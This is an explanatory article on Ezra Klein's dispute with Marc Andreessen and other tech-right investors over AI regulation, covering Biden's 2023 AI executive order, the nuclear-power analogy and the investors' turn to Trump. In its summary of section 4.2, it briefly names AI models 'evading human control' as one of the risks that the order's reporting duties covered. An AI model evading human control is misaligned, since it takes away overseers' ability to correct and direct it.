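# Ezra Klein on Silicon Valley's turn to Trump and the tech right's opposition to AI regulation

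## Background: Klein, the investors and the Biden AI order

Ezra Klein is an American journalist who writes a column for The New York Times and hosts its podcast *The Ezra Klein Show*. Since October 2023 he has argued, in print and on air, with a group of technology investors whose best-known spokesman is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The dispute began over an essay about progress. It became a dispute about American politics in 2024, when Andreessen and several other prominent investors backed Donald Trump for president. After Trump won, it was also about government, because some of the investors gained a say in how the United States oversees artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the dispute is about an AI executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, which people on both sides have described rather loosely.

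### Klein

Klein made his name as a blogger in the mid-2000s, then blogged for The American Prospect and The Washington Post. He co-founded the news site Vox in 2014 and moved to the Times in 2020. This biography comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit that interviewed him about AI rules in 2023.

At the time of the interview, Klein thought that an open campaign to slow AI down would lose politically. He preferred to make companies meet a standard before they could release a product, which he expected would cause delay. One example was interpretability, the ability to explain why a model produces a given output. He thought Congress could win a fight over a requirement so strict that none of the major systems of the day would pass. He also wanted the companies that build the underlying models to bear some legal liability, under the ordinary test of what a maker could reasonably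 have foreseen. Under that test, a microwave company is liable if its oven explodes, but not if somebody uses the oven as a club. He was less enthusiastic about independent audits. He had talked to some of the auditors and was "very far from convinced" that anyone understood the models well enough, and he worried that a passed audit would reassure people without good reason.

In 2023 Klein was also unsure how fast the technology would move, but by March 2025 most of that doubt had gone. He opened *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), an episode of his podcast The Ezra Klein Show, by saying that people in AI companies and in government kept telling him artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within two to three years. He defined AGI as a system that can do basically anything a person can do behind a computer, and do it better than most people. "And I think they're right,"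 he said, which would put its arrival between early 2027 and early 2028. His guest, Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's White House special adviser on AI, was a little more cautious. He expected something like AGI within about four years and disliked the term.

Klein pressed Buchanan from two directions in that conversation. When Buchanan argued from the history of railways that safety standards help a technology to spread, Klein brought up nuclear power, which its advocates believe regulators largely stifled after a few frightening accidents. But he also asked why, if AI might be the most important technology in history, the Biden administration had left nearly everything voluntary and had so few ideas about the workers it might displace. In *Abundance*, published the same month, he and the journalist Derek Thompson argue more generally that liberals should remove obstacles to building homes,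 clean energy and new technology. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)* (2025), he gave the economist Tyler Cowen the example of a San Francisco public toilet estimated to cost $1.7 million, which he blamed on procedures that had accumulated without anyone asking for them.

So Klein shares some of the investors' impatience with government, but he disagrees with them about whether AI companies should have to prove anything to the government.

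### The investors, and who else was in Silicon Valley

Andreessen became famous in the 1990s for Netscape Navigator, an early web browser. He and Ben Horowitz later founded Andreessen Horowitz, often written a16z, a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young companies in the hope that a few will become very large. It has invested heavily in AI and cryptocurrency, so its founders have a financial interest in how the federal government treats both. They also reach an audience through their own podcast, which they used in *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) to promote the essay that set off the argument with Klein.

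People often use the term "tech right" for Andreessen and the other technology investors, founders and political allies who moved to Trump's side around 2024. The writer Richard Hanania seems to have coined it in a 2023 newsletter post, according to RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025). Hanania was describing the rightward turn of Andreessen and two former PayPal colleagues, Elon Musk and David Sacks.

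Most of them did move to Trump from elsewhere. In 2016 Andreessen and Sacks supported Hillary Clinton, as Fortune (2024) recalled. The investor Peter Thiel, who is usually counted as part of the tech right too, backed Trump that year, eight years before the others, and caused a stir by speaking for him at the Republican convention. Sacks and Andreessen were not lifelong Democrats, however. The New York Review of Books pointed out that both had backed the Republican Mitt Romney in 2012.

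The group was small. On 17 July 2024 Sacks posted a list of Trump's supporters in technology and finance and invited others to join them. The list, which Fortune reproduced, had 17 names, including Andreessen, Horowitz, Musk and Thiel. The New York Review judged during the campaign that Trumpism remained a minority tendency even among the industry's elite.

Among employees it was rarer still. Silicon Valley had sent something like 70 to 80 percent of its political donations to Democrats since 2000, by RealClearBooks' account, and the workforce kept to that habit in 2024. India West reported these sums from employees to the two presidential campaigns:

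| Company | To Kamala Harris | To Donald Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $1 million | $116,000 |
| Microsoft | $1.1 million | $88,000 |
| Apple | $861,000 | $44,000 |
| Meta | $835,000 | $25,000 |

The ratio runs from about nine to one at Amazon to more than thirty to one at Meta. Such figures are rough because donors are not typical employees, and the data behind a similar report, Fox Business' *Tech heavyweights and rank-and-file divided on Trump vs Harris*, include gifts from owners and immediate family as well as staff. Jones (2024), in *Elon Musk's employees don't share his politics*, found that staff at X, Tesla and SpaceX had also given overwhelmingly to Democrats while Musk was spending more than $75 million to elect Trump and other Republicans. Almost seven in ten Silicon Valley voters voted against Trump, according to Fortune (2025).

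The position of a third group, the chief executives of Meta, Google and Apple, is less clear. They stood near Trump at his inauguration in January 2025, but attending an inauguration is much weaker evidence of support than endorsing him six months earlier, when he might still have lost. Many observers nonetheless took the scene as proof that the whole industry had changed sides. "Silicon Valley's turn to Trump" is shorthand for a decision by a fairly small number of very rich people.

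### What the Biden AI order required

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only where an existing law already gives the government that power, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, mostly gave officials tasks, such as writing guidelines, delivering reports and speeding up visas. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the order as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector.

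The part that mattered most to AI companies was section 4.2. Under the published text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in the Federal Register, the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, what the order called a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, for instance by helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon, by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or by evading human control. Such a company had to tell the government, on a continuing basis,

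- what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that work from intruders;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which in effect are the model) and how the company guarded them;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm, and what the company had done to make it safer.

Biden used computing power as a stand-in for danger because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. A computer doing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to finish that many. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the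 clusters' location and computing power. The cut-off was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, and a cluster of that size running at full capacity would pass the threshold for models in about twelve days. Buchanan told Klein that the duty to share test results really applied only to the top couple of labs.

Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of private industry for national defence. This was a bold use of the statute, but the requirements he imposed were more modest. The companies had to make disclosures, but section 4.2 set no score that a model had to reach and gave no official the power to refuse a licence or stop a release. Owners of computing clusters had to report them but did not need permission to run them, although Fortune's account of the investors' complaints in 2024 describes an order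 "that would regulate who could operate supercomputers".

Buchanan's description also needs correcting, because it understated the order. He told Klein that the administration had taken just one step close to regulation. The leading labs had already promised to test their models for safety, and the government then required them to share the results. Some chief executives, he added, estimated that this took one employee one day. But the cluster reports were compulsory as well, and Biden also directed the Commerce Department, under a separate emergency-powers law, to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Other parts of the order prepared for stronger measures. Agencies were to take steps towards making safety guidelines mandatory in critical infrastructure such as power and water, and the Department of Homeland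 Security was to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" models that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Little of the order was binding on the day Biden signed it, but an opponent of regulation could fairly see it as a first step towards more.

Section 5.3 of the order, on competition, leans towards what the investors say they wanted. It directed agencies to promote competition in AI, watch for dominant firms that control key inputs such as chips and computing power, and open up opportunities for small businesses. The measures were fairly thin, though. Biden only "encouraged" the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its powers, and the prize money he told the Small Business Administration to prioritise came to at most $2 million, a trivial sum in this industry. The section is decent evidence that the White House had not set out to hand AI to a few large companies,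 but it does little to show that start-ups would have been better off.

Much of the rest was voluntary or undecided. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, was to write guidelines for safe development and testing, which companies could follow or ignore. The administration also set up an AI Safety Institute, and Buchanan described its work with the labs as purely voluntary. Biden asked only for a public consultation and a report on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Whether to restrict these models mattered a good deal to start-up investors, because a small company can build on a published model without paying to train its own. The report came out around July 2024, and Buchanan said it found no evidence yet that would justify restrictions.

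### The order of events

The main dates are these:

- **16 October 2023.** Andreessen publishes *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) on his firm's website.
- **26 October 2023.** Klein answers it in the Times with a column, "The Reactionary Futurism of Marc Andreessen", which New Savanna's *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism* (2023) excerpted the same day.
- **30 October 2023.** Biden signs the AI order.
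- **16 July 2024.** Andreessen and Horowitz endorse Trump in a 90-minute podcast, giving taxes, AI and cryptocurrency as their main reasons.
- **20 January 2025.** Trump revokes the AI order on his first day back in office.

Trump revoked the Biden AI order in one line of The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), where it was the 59th of 78 Biden actions cancelled. In the opening paragraphs he complains about diversity programmes, the border and climate rules, and gives no reason related to AI. A second order later that month (Federal Register, 2025) was more specific. In it Trump told three officials, including the special adviser for AI and crypto (a new post that went to Sacks), to look for anything agencies had done under the Biden order that might hinder American dominance in AI.

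Andreessen published his manifesto two weeks before Biden signed the AI order, so he cannot have been responding to its terms. He may well have been responding to talk of AI rules in general. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had already set out a framework for AI legislation, and Andreessen wrote in the manifesto that any slowing of AI "will cost lives". Klein's column, which described the manifesto and Andreessen's outlook as "reactionary futurism", also appeared before the order, by four days.

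The order could have influenced Andreessen and Horowitz's endorsement of Trump in July 2024. By then it had been in force for more than eight months, Trump had promised to repeal it, and the two men named it among their grievances. But other events could have influenced them too. Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024) noted that the pledges of support from Andreessen, Musk and Sacks followed the attempt on Trump's life and his choice of JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, as running mate. The shift may also have begun earlier. In Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right*, the economics blogger Noah Smith recalled a start-up founder telling him in a San Francisco bar, about two years before the endorsements, that the industry was shifting towards Trump. That is one anecdote, but if the founder was right, the shift had begun more than a year before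 Biden issued the order.

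## Klein's case against the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

### The manifesto

Andreessen's manifesto is a long series of short declarations, many of which begin "We believe". He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in the developed world are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that long-run growth depends on technology. He thinks free markets are the best way to organise an economy, because buyers and sellers each hold a little of the relevant knowledge and no central planner can gather it all. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of the value it produces. The rest goes to everybody else, which in his view makes innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic".

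He calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine". Falling prices leave people with money to spend on other things, entrepreneurs invent new products to meet the demand, and prices fall again. He defines accelerationism as the deliberate effort to keep this cycle going.

AI matters to the argument because Andreessen regards it as a "universal problem solver". He lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death it could fix, and he infers that anyone who slows AI down is letting people die. He calls such deaths "a form of murder". This puts the burden of proof on regulators, but it leaves out the people who could die if companies release AI too early. Andreessen doesn't estimate the deaths from either delay or early release.

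Near the end, Andreessen lists his enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. Some are what one would expect from a free-market investor, such as central planning, bureaucracy and monopoly. But he also names "existential risk" (the danger that a technology could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), "trust and safety" (the work of keeping abuse off online platforms), "tech ethics", "risk management", and the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until there is good evidence that it is safe. He treats these as names for a sixty-year "mass demoralization campaign".

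Even readers with some sympathy for Andreessen thought the list was a mistake. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* pointed out that his firm has a written code of ethics, and that Meta, where he is a director, employs a large trust-and-safety workforce. Axios guessed he meant that companies and governments had taken good ideas too far, which would be much easier to defend but isn't what he wrote. He also called techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejected that description the day after the essay appeared, and it is hard to see how a programme against regulation, central planning and universal basic income could be apolitical.

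### Reactionary futurism

Klein made a similar complaint about the label in his column of 26 October 2023. He thought "techno-optimist" was a bad name because the essay's views on technology, which he found crude, were not what made it distinctive. In the excerpts that New Savanna published, he says the essay is distinctive because Andreessen combines a reactionary's disgust at present society with a futurist's high hopes for the future, an outlook Klein called "reactionary futurism". He read the list of enemies as covering anyone who might tie technology to social goals or limit the people who build it. He added that one of Andreessen's charges, that experts are "playing God with everyone else's lives", arguably fits the technologists Andreessen admires.

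Klein agreed with Andreessen that regulators had been too heavy-handed with nuclear power, although he noted that the industry had run into similar trouble in countries with very different cultures and rules. He also agreed that people undervalue ambition and merit in some ways, and that the left in particular has a "dysfunctional relationship with individual achievement". He wanted a synthesis that recognized these virtues, and complained that Andreessen had not attempted one.

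Klein's most concrete objection was that Andreessen devotes a whole section to energy without mentioning solar power, wind power or batteries, all of which had made stunning advances that Klein credited to public policy. Klein suspected that Andreessen ignored this success because it would make heroes of his villains. Andreessen did leave these technologies out, but Klein is guessing at the motive, and how much credit public policy deserves is open to some argument. MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S* reports that the cost of solar panels and lithium-ion batteries fell by 95 percent over a few decades, and quotes the energy researcher Jessika Trancik crediting part of the fall to standardised factory production. Subsidies may well have created the demand that let those factories grow, but Andreessen could fairly reply that manufacturers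 deserve much of the credit.

Klein ended the column by predicting that reactionary futurism, though "accelerationist in affect", would slow things down in practice. He argued that if the people who build technology sneer at so much of society, the electorate will turn against the politics of growth, "just as it did before", and trust will be lost too. This claim about the effect of tone is difficult to test.

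### Few rules, a failure, a clampdown

Two years later, Klein gave a different reason for the same prediction. In December 2025, the host of The Last Invention, a podcast about AI, asked him where he and Andreessen disagreed about nuclear power. Klein replied that Andreessen would turn out to be a "decelerationist", according to StationLM's *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025), a machine-made transcript.

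Klein argued that if a government lets companies release a powerful technology before it can deal with the problems, something will at some point go horribly and visibly wrong. Frightened people will then demand that somebody stop the technology, without carefully weighing it against the alternatives (coal, in the case of nuclear power), and politicians will write harsh rules in a hurry. Leaving companies unchecked is therefore "the fastest way to get this whole thing at some point shut down". Klein named Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as the accidents that provoked this reaction against nuclear power. Fukushima impressed him most, because it killed very few people and yet froze the industry in Japan, a country with strong geopolitical reasons to want reactors.

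Andreessen draws the opposite lesson from the same industry. In the manifesto he recalls Project Independence, which he describes as President Richard Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. In a clip that the podcast's host played to Klein, he gave the dates as 1972 and 1980, and said the country never built the plants because the political system blocked them. He blames the precautionary principle, which he believes people invented to stop civilian nuclear power, and the rules of the 1970s, which he said made new plants all but impossible. He pointed out that the first plant with a design approved by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission itself, the federal body that licenses reactors, had only recently gone into service, in Georgia and far over budget.

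Klein and Andreessen both think regulators went too far. Klein thinks accidents led to the panic, and that sensible early rules might have prevented it. Andreessen thinks the fear itself was the mistake, and that early rules for AI would repeat it.

On The Ezra Klein Show, Buchanan cited a more encouraging precedent, the railways. Early American trains crashed so often that many people would not ride them. Railways then adopted air brakes, a standard track width and block signals, which tell a driver whether another train is on the same stretch of track. Not everyone welcomed these measures, but Buchanan credited them with creating the railway system of the late nineteenth century. He conceded that some safety rules do stifle a technology.

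The railway example is decent evidence that safety and growth can go together, but it helps Klein less than it seems to. By Buchanan's account, the crashes came first and the remedies followed, and the public did not shut the railways down in between. That is fairly close to the attitude Klein attributed to Trump and Musk in the same conversation, which was to move fast and deal with problems afterwards. Buchanan's examples are also mostly technical inventions. He said policy played a part "to some degree", which leaves open how much of the improvement the companies would have made without any rules.

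### When American utilities stopped ordering reactors

In the United States, the collapse of nuclear power mostly did not follow the accidents, which counts against Klein's account. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the one at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down in March 1979, according to data compiled by the energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman. Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* dates the last order to 1978 and adds that utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40 percent of all the cancellations came before 1979. Devanney, who supports nuclear power, also writes in *The anti nukes scuppered nuclear* that it was "dead before Three Mile Island".

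The main reason was probably that utilities no longer needed the electricity. Demand grew by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, but growth fell to around 3 percent after the oil shocks. Utilities like to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand. Koomey shows that they had 35 percent more by 1975 and stayed above 30 percent until at least 1984. Interest rates also reached about 20 percent around 1980, which was ruinous for anyone who had to borrow for a decade before selling any power. Builders had added to their own problems by starting some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete.

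These figures are awkward for Andreessen too, because utilities were not waiting for permission to build a thousand reactors after Nixon announced Project Independence in November 1973. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* records that by the end of September 1974, utilities had postponed 70 reactors they had already ordered, because demand was falling and they could not easily raise the money.

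Andreessen, however, has the stronger case on the timing of the rules. The number of federal guides on how to design and build a reactor rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. Pielke explains in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that regulators often applied the new guides to plants already under construction, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. All of that happened before Three Mile Island. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama shook public confidence in 1975, but the number of guides was already rising by then. Klein's sequence also requires the industry to have begun with few rules, but the Atomic Energy Commission was licensing reactors well before any famous accident. American nuclear power is therefore a poor example of what happens when a government lets companies operate with few restrictions.

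### What the accident did to costs

The accident still did damage. Reactors that were under construction in March 1979 and opened later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants, and took 2.2 times as long to build. These reactors made up about a third of the American fleet, according to *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power. Pielke takes the cost and construction-time figures from a study of "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built in one night with no interest to pay, so high interest rates cannot directly explain the difference. But the comparison probably exaggerates the accident's effect, because costs were already climbing steeply and the later plants would have cost more anyway.

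Poberejsky and Gex (2024) go much further. In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, they argue that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet, and that a continued build-out could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. But they assume that the country was on its way to 1,000 plants by 2000, which seems very unlikely given what utilities were doing with their orders from 1974 onwards.

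*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), the most detailed study of costs, attributes a substantial share of the increase to safety rules, but well short of all of it. It found that costs more than doubled each time total US capacity doubled, whereas most manufactured goods get cheaper as more are made. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering services and on-site supervision. The study also examined the containment building, a steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in. It attributed about 30 percent of the building's cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety inspection and supervision that slowed the work, and a similar share to design changes. Much of the rest came from lower worker productivity that had little to do with safety, caused by problems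 such as missing tools and materials.

That breakdown calls for caution because the containment building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total in the period when the researchers could compare the two, and they could not cleanly separate safety from the other reasons for redesigning the building. In Klein's favour, they also found that the amount of steel and concrete workers installed per hour dropped abruptly between 1979 and 1980, just after the accident. Over the whole period, it fell five or six times faster than in American construction generally.

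### Other countries

Klein said on the podcast that disasters, or the fear of them, had slowed nuclear power in practically every advanced society. If so, costs and construction should have gone wrong in much the same way everywhere. Pielke's figures, in 2010 dollars per kilowatt of capacity, do not fit that well:

| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about $1,000 (1960s) | nearly $11,000 (completed after 1979) |
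| Japan | $1,300–2,400 (begun up to the late 1970s) | $2,200–5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) |
| South Korea | about $3,500 (begun 1972) | $1,762–2,061 (begun 2008–13) |
| China | about $5,180 (begun 1987) | about $1,300 (most recent) |

Researchers disagree about how far to trust such numbers. Pielke took most of them from Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), who covered 349 reactors in seven countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* and concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) accused them of cherry-picking data and including misleading figures from early demonstration reactors. Eash-Gates and colleagues add that almost nobody has independently checked the costs that China, Japan and South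 Korea report. Even if those costs are unreliable, these countries built reactors faster than most after 1990, so Chernobyl did not stop them.

The evidence from Western Europe gives Klein more support on one point, since France, Germany and Britain all had rising costs and delays, as his column implied. But Koomey notes that none of them had an accident like Three Mile Island, which suggests that these problems can occur without one. Klein's best example is still Fukushima's effect on Japan.

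According to Pielke, the countries that kept costs down did so by choosing a design, building it repeatedly and not changing the rules during construction. In South Korea and China, state-owned companies did the building. Their success fits poorly with the manifesto's claim that central planning is doomed to fail, and better with Klein's complaint that Andreessen ignores what governments have achieved in energy.

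### Whether AI could go the same way

The nuclear record supports a narrower version of Klein's argument, that rules which arrive late and change halfway through a project can be very expensive. That is a reason to settle the rules early. The record is much weaker evidence that a technology with few rules will eventually be shut down.

Klein did not think a shutdown of AI was very likely. One reason he gave on the podcast was that AI is far more of a "dual-use" technology, with everyday benefits as well as dangers, than nuclear weapons are. Nuclear power would have been a fairer comparison, since reactors are useful too, but he had made the underlying point earlier in the interview. People use chatbots to cheat on homework or ask about their personal lives, and he had just sent ChatGPT a photograph of his untidy desk and received helpful advice. As people get used to this, he said, they find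 it harder to believe that the technology could kill them. If a government withdrew chatbots, users would complain the same day, whereas households notice no difference when a utility cancels a nuclear plant, because electricity from coal is the same.

The caveat considerably weakens the prediction. Klein had just said there was a "very, very strong chance" of a backlash severe enough to destabilise society or bring long pauses. If AI's everyday uses make a long pause unlikely, the more plausible danger for Andreessen is that frightened legislators will write bad rules and apply them to systems already in use. Those rules could slow AI down, as new rules slowed the reactors that were half built in 1979, but changing software usually costs much less than rebuilding a concrete wall.

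## Why the investors backed Trump: four explanations

Andreessen and Horowitz say they backed Trump because the Biden administration threatened start-ups, and Andreessen now puts most of the emphasis on AI. Biden's former AI adviser answers that the administration wanted more competition in AI. Klein puts more weight on tech executives' anger at their own employees. Critics on the left think the investors wanted money, power and a president who would meet with them. These accounts overlap a good deal, and most of the evidence for the first three comes from people with a stake in being believed.

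### What Andreessen says officials told him

Andreessen and Horowitz went to Washington in May 2024 to complain about AI policy. Andreessen has given at least four accounts of what they heard there, each with a different emphasis.

The earliest version comes from the podcast in which the two men endorsed Trump, about two months after the trip. According to Fortune, their chief complaint then was a Biden Treasury proposal to tax unrealised capital gains (increases in the value of things the owner has not sold) at 25 percent a year for people above a $100 million threshold. A start-up founder's wealth is mostly shares that are hard to sell, so Andreessen expected founders to give up a slice of their companies every year to pay the tax. He called the proposal "the final straw". On AI, he said White House officials had told him that the government classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear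 era and could do the same to mathematics. He called this quotation "verbatim".

By November, when Andreessen spoke to the podcaster Joe Rogan, he was describing the AI meetings as the turning point. Rogan asked what one does after a meeting like that, and Andreessen answered, "You go endorse Donald Trump!" The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* includes the exchange and says he endorsed Trump as soon as he walked out of the door. He repeated the story to the journalist Bari Weiss in December, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), and to the Times columnist Ross Douthat in January 2025. Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reprints a long extract from the Douthat interview.

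| Audience | What officials believed or planned, as the investors told it | What moved Andreessen |
|---|---|---|
| Their own podcast, July 2024 | Only a few companies would be able to field big models | The tax proposal, on top of AI and crypto |
| Joe Rogan, November 2024 | The government would control two or three companies, and start-ups could not succeed | The AI meetings, and banks closing founders' accounts |
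| Bari Weiss, December 2024 | Two or three companies in a "government cocoon", protected from competition | The meetings played a key role |
| Ross Douthat, January 2025 | Two or three large companies under direct regulation, and no start-ups | The attack on crypto, then the threat of the same for AI |

In the first row, Horowitz complained in July that White House officials thought they knew "that only a few companies will be able to field big models". *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a hostile post on the technology-policy blog Techdirt, quotes him. He was describing a forecast, and a fairly common one given what large models cost to train. From November onwards, Andreessen instead described a plan to make that forecast come true.

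Andreessen also asked in July whether the administration was creating an AI cartel out of "ignorance" or "malevolence". That question is odd if officials had told him two months earlier that a cartel was the policy. He may have meant it rhetorically, and neither Fortune nor Techdirt prints the whole 90 minutes. Still, his July account is the closest to the event and the mildest about start-ups.

The physics remark, by contrast, was stronger in the July version. Andreessen then quoted an official as saying the government "will classify any area of math" that it thought was leading in a bad direction. In the version he gave Douthat, the official said only that the government would do so "if we need to". At least one of the quotations must be inexact, but both tell the same basic story, which is specific enough that an official may well have said something like it. Even the conditional version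 would alarm an investor in AI companies.

It isn't clear who said any of this. TechCrunch pointed out that nobody knew whom Andreessen had met or how the others remembered the meetings. Horowitz had named three people in July: chief of staff Jeff Zients, national security adviser Jake Sullivan and commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. But he was listing officials the two men had met in general, and did not attribute the alarming remarks to any of them. Andreessen told Douthat that the speakers were very senior people "in the inner core".

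The meetings probably strengthened a view Andreessen already held. TechCrunch noted that he had published an essay against AI regulation in June 2023 and that his firm had invested in Mistral AI, Character.AI and Elon Musk's xAI.

### Crypto

Andreessen told Douthat that the government "absolutely tried to kill" the crypto industry, and that he saw its methods as the start of what it would do to AI. His main complaint was that regulators never defined the rules and sued companies anyway. They also sent Wells notices, which warn a company of a possible lawsuit and which he considered close to a death sentence for a start-up. He told Rogan that banks had "debanked" about 30 technology founders in four years, closing their accounts or refusing to open them. He blamed the administration and said the founders had no hearing or appeal.

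Horowitz and Andreessen were open about their financial interest. In the July podcast, Horowitz called their firm the largest investor in companies working on blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrency. But Fortune observed that neither man mentioned the fraud at the crypto exchange FTX, which gave regulators an obvious reason to look harder at the industry, or venture capital firms' part in the run on Silicon Valley Bank.

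The two men's complaint about crypto is more believable than their complaint about AI, because regulators were already suing crypto companies, while on AI the men were mostly objecting to what the government might do next.

### Buchanan's reply

On The Ezra Klein Show in March 2025, Klein played Ben Buchanan a clip of Andreessen describing the May trip in much the same words he had used with Douthat. Klein asked whether Buchanan had been part of the conversation Andreessen described. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once, without saying when, and remembered him raising concerns about start-ups and competitiveness.

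Klein also asked whether the clip described their meeting fairly. Buchanan did not say yes or no, but said the administration's record showed it wanted "a dynamic ecosystem". He cited the competition section of the Biden AI order, a budget-office memo telling agencies to buy AI from a wide variety of vendors, and provisions in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip-making. He later added the July 2024 report that had found no case yet for restricting open-weight models. He said the leading labs had not known the duty to share safety test results was coming and did not all welcome it. He called the idea that they had asked for it "simply not true".

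Some of this is good evidence. Officials who had decided in May to end the open release of AI code would have been unlikely to publish a report in July against restricting it. Antitrust officials from the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department had also attended a White House listening session on AI and competition that January (White House, 2024). But Andreessen's claim was partly about what an official said he hoped to do in a second Biden term, and the administration's first-term record cannot settle that.

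Buchanan also conceded that "structural dynamics" would push AI towards big companies, though he said the administration was working against this. One such dynamic is scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power, which favours whoever can afford the most. Buchanan's view is close to the belief Horowitz complained about in July, which may explain the quarrel. An official might have told the two investors, as a regrettable fact, that only two or three companies would be able to compete, and they might well have taken it as a threat because they thought the same government had just tried to destroy crypto.

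Klein also suggested that Andreessen was arguing with a view Klein had heard from AI safety advocates, though not necessarily from the administration. According to this view, the government will have to regulate the strongest models once they become powerful enough, and it must control the weights because it can't regulate models that anyone can download and run on a laptop. Somebody who believed this could easily have told Andreessen that the days of releasing code on the internet were over. Klein offered no evidence that anyone in the White House said this, and he didn't press Buchanan on the exact words.

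Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, disputed Andreessen's claim more bluntly. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he told Weiss, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said he had been in rooms with the administration and other AI companies, and that nobody had proposed such an arrangement. In the same interview he called Biden's officials "not that effective," so he had little reason to protect them. But OpenAI would have been part of the cartel, which gave him a reason to deny that one existed.

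David Sacks revived the claim in March 2026, during the Trump administration's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026) reports that he replied "True" to the old clip and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. Sacks did not work for Biden, and the jobs people took in 2025 are poor evidence of what they said in 2024. The evidence for the quotations is still Andreessen's own account, which Horowitz partly supports.

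### Klein's "vibe shift"

Two months before he spoke to Buchanan, Klein asked in *Why Trump’s, GOP’s slim victories don’t feel that way* (2025) why a win of 1.5 points in the popular vote felt like a rout. Part of his answer bears on the separate question of why a few investors endorsed Trump.

Klein started from a list that Tyler Cowen drew up in July 2024 to explain why the culture was moving towards Trump. Cowen's causes included a backlash against "wokeness", disorder at the border and a breakup between the Democrats and the big technology companies. Klein thought the list's most important omission was the anger that chief executives, especially in technology, felt towards their own workers. In his account, companies moved left in the early 2020s, partly because their employees pushed them, and the executives came to resent it. Trump's victory then gave them cover to do what they had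 long wanted to do.

Klein doesn't mention AI policy in the column, and he mentions crypto only as a culture that Trump's campaign embraced. He gave AI a little more weight in the Buchanan interview, where he said that safety advocates' influence on the Biden administration had produced a backlash among accelerationists.

Andreessen's own recollections fit Klein's account rather well. In Hoover Institution's *It's Morning Again in America*, an interview recorded after the election, he described an unwritten bargain he calls "the Deal". A founder built a company, got rich and gave the money away, and in return received admiration from the press and support from Democratic governments. He said the bargain began to break down in 2013, when employees at the social media companies he was involved with turned to activism. In Douthat and Andreessen (2025), *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into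 Trump’s Arms*, he put it more sharply, saying that the typical Harvard recruit of 2006 wanted to know when the next promotion was coming, but by 2013 the typical recruit wanted to burn the system down.

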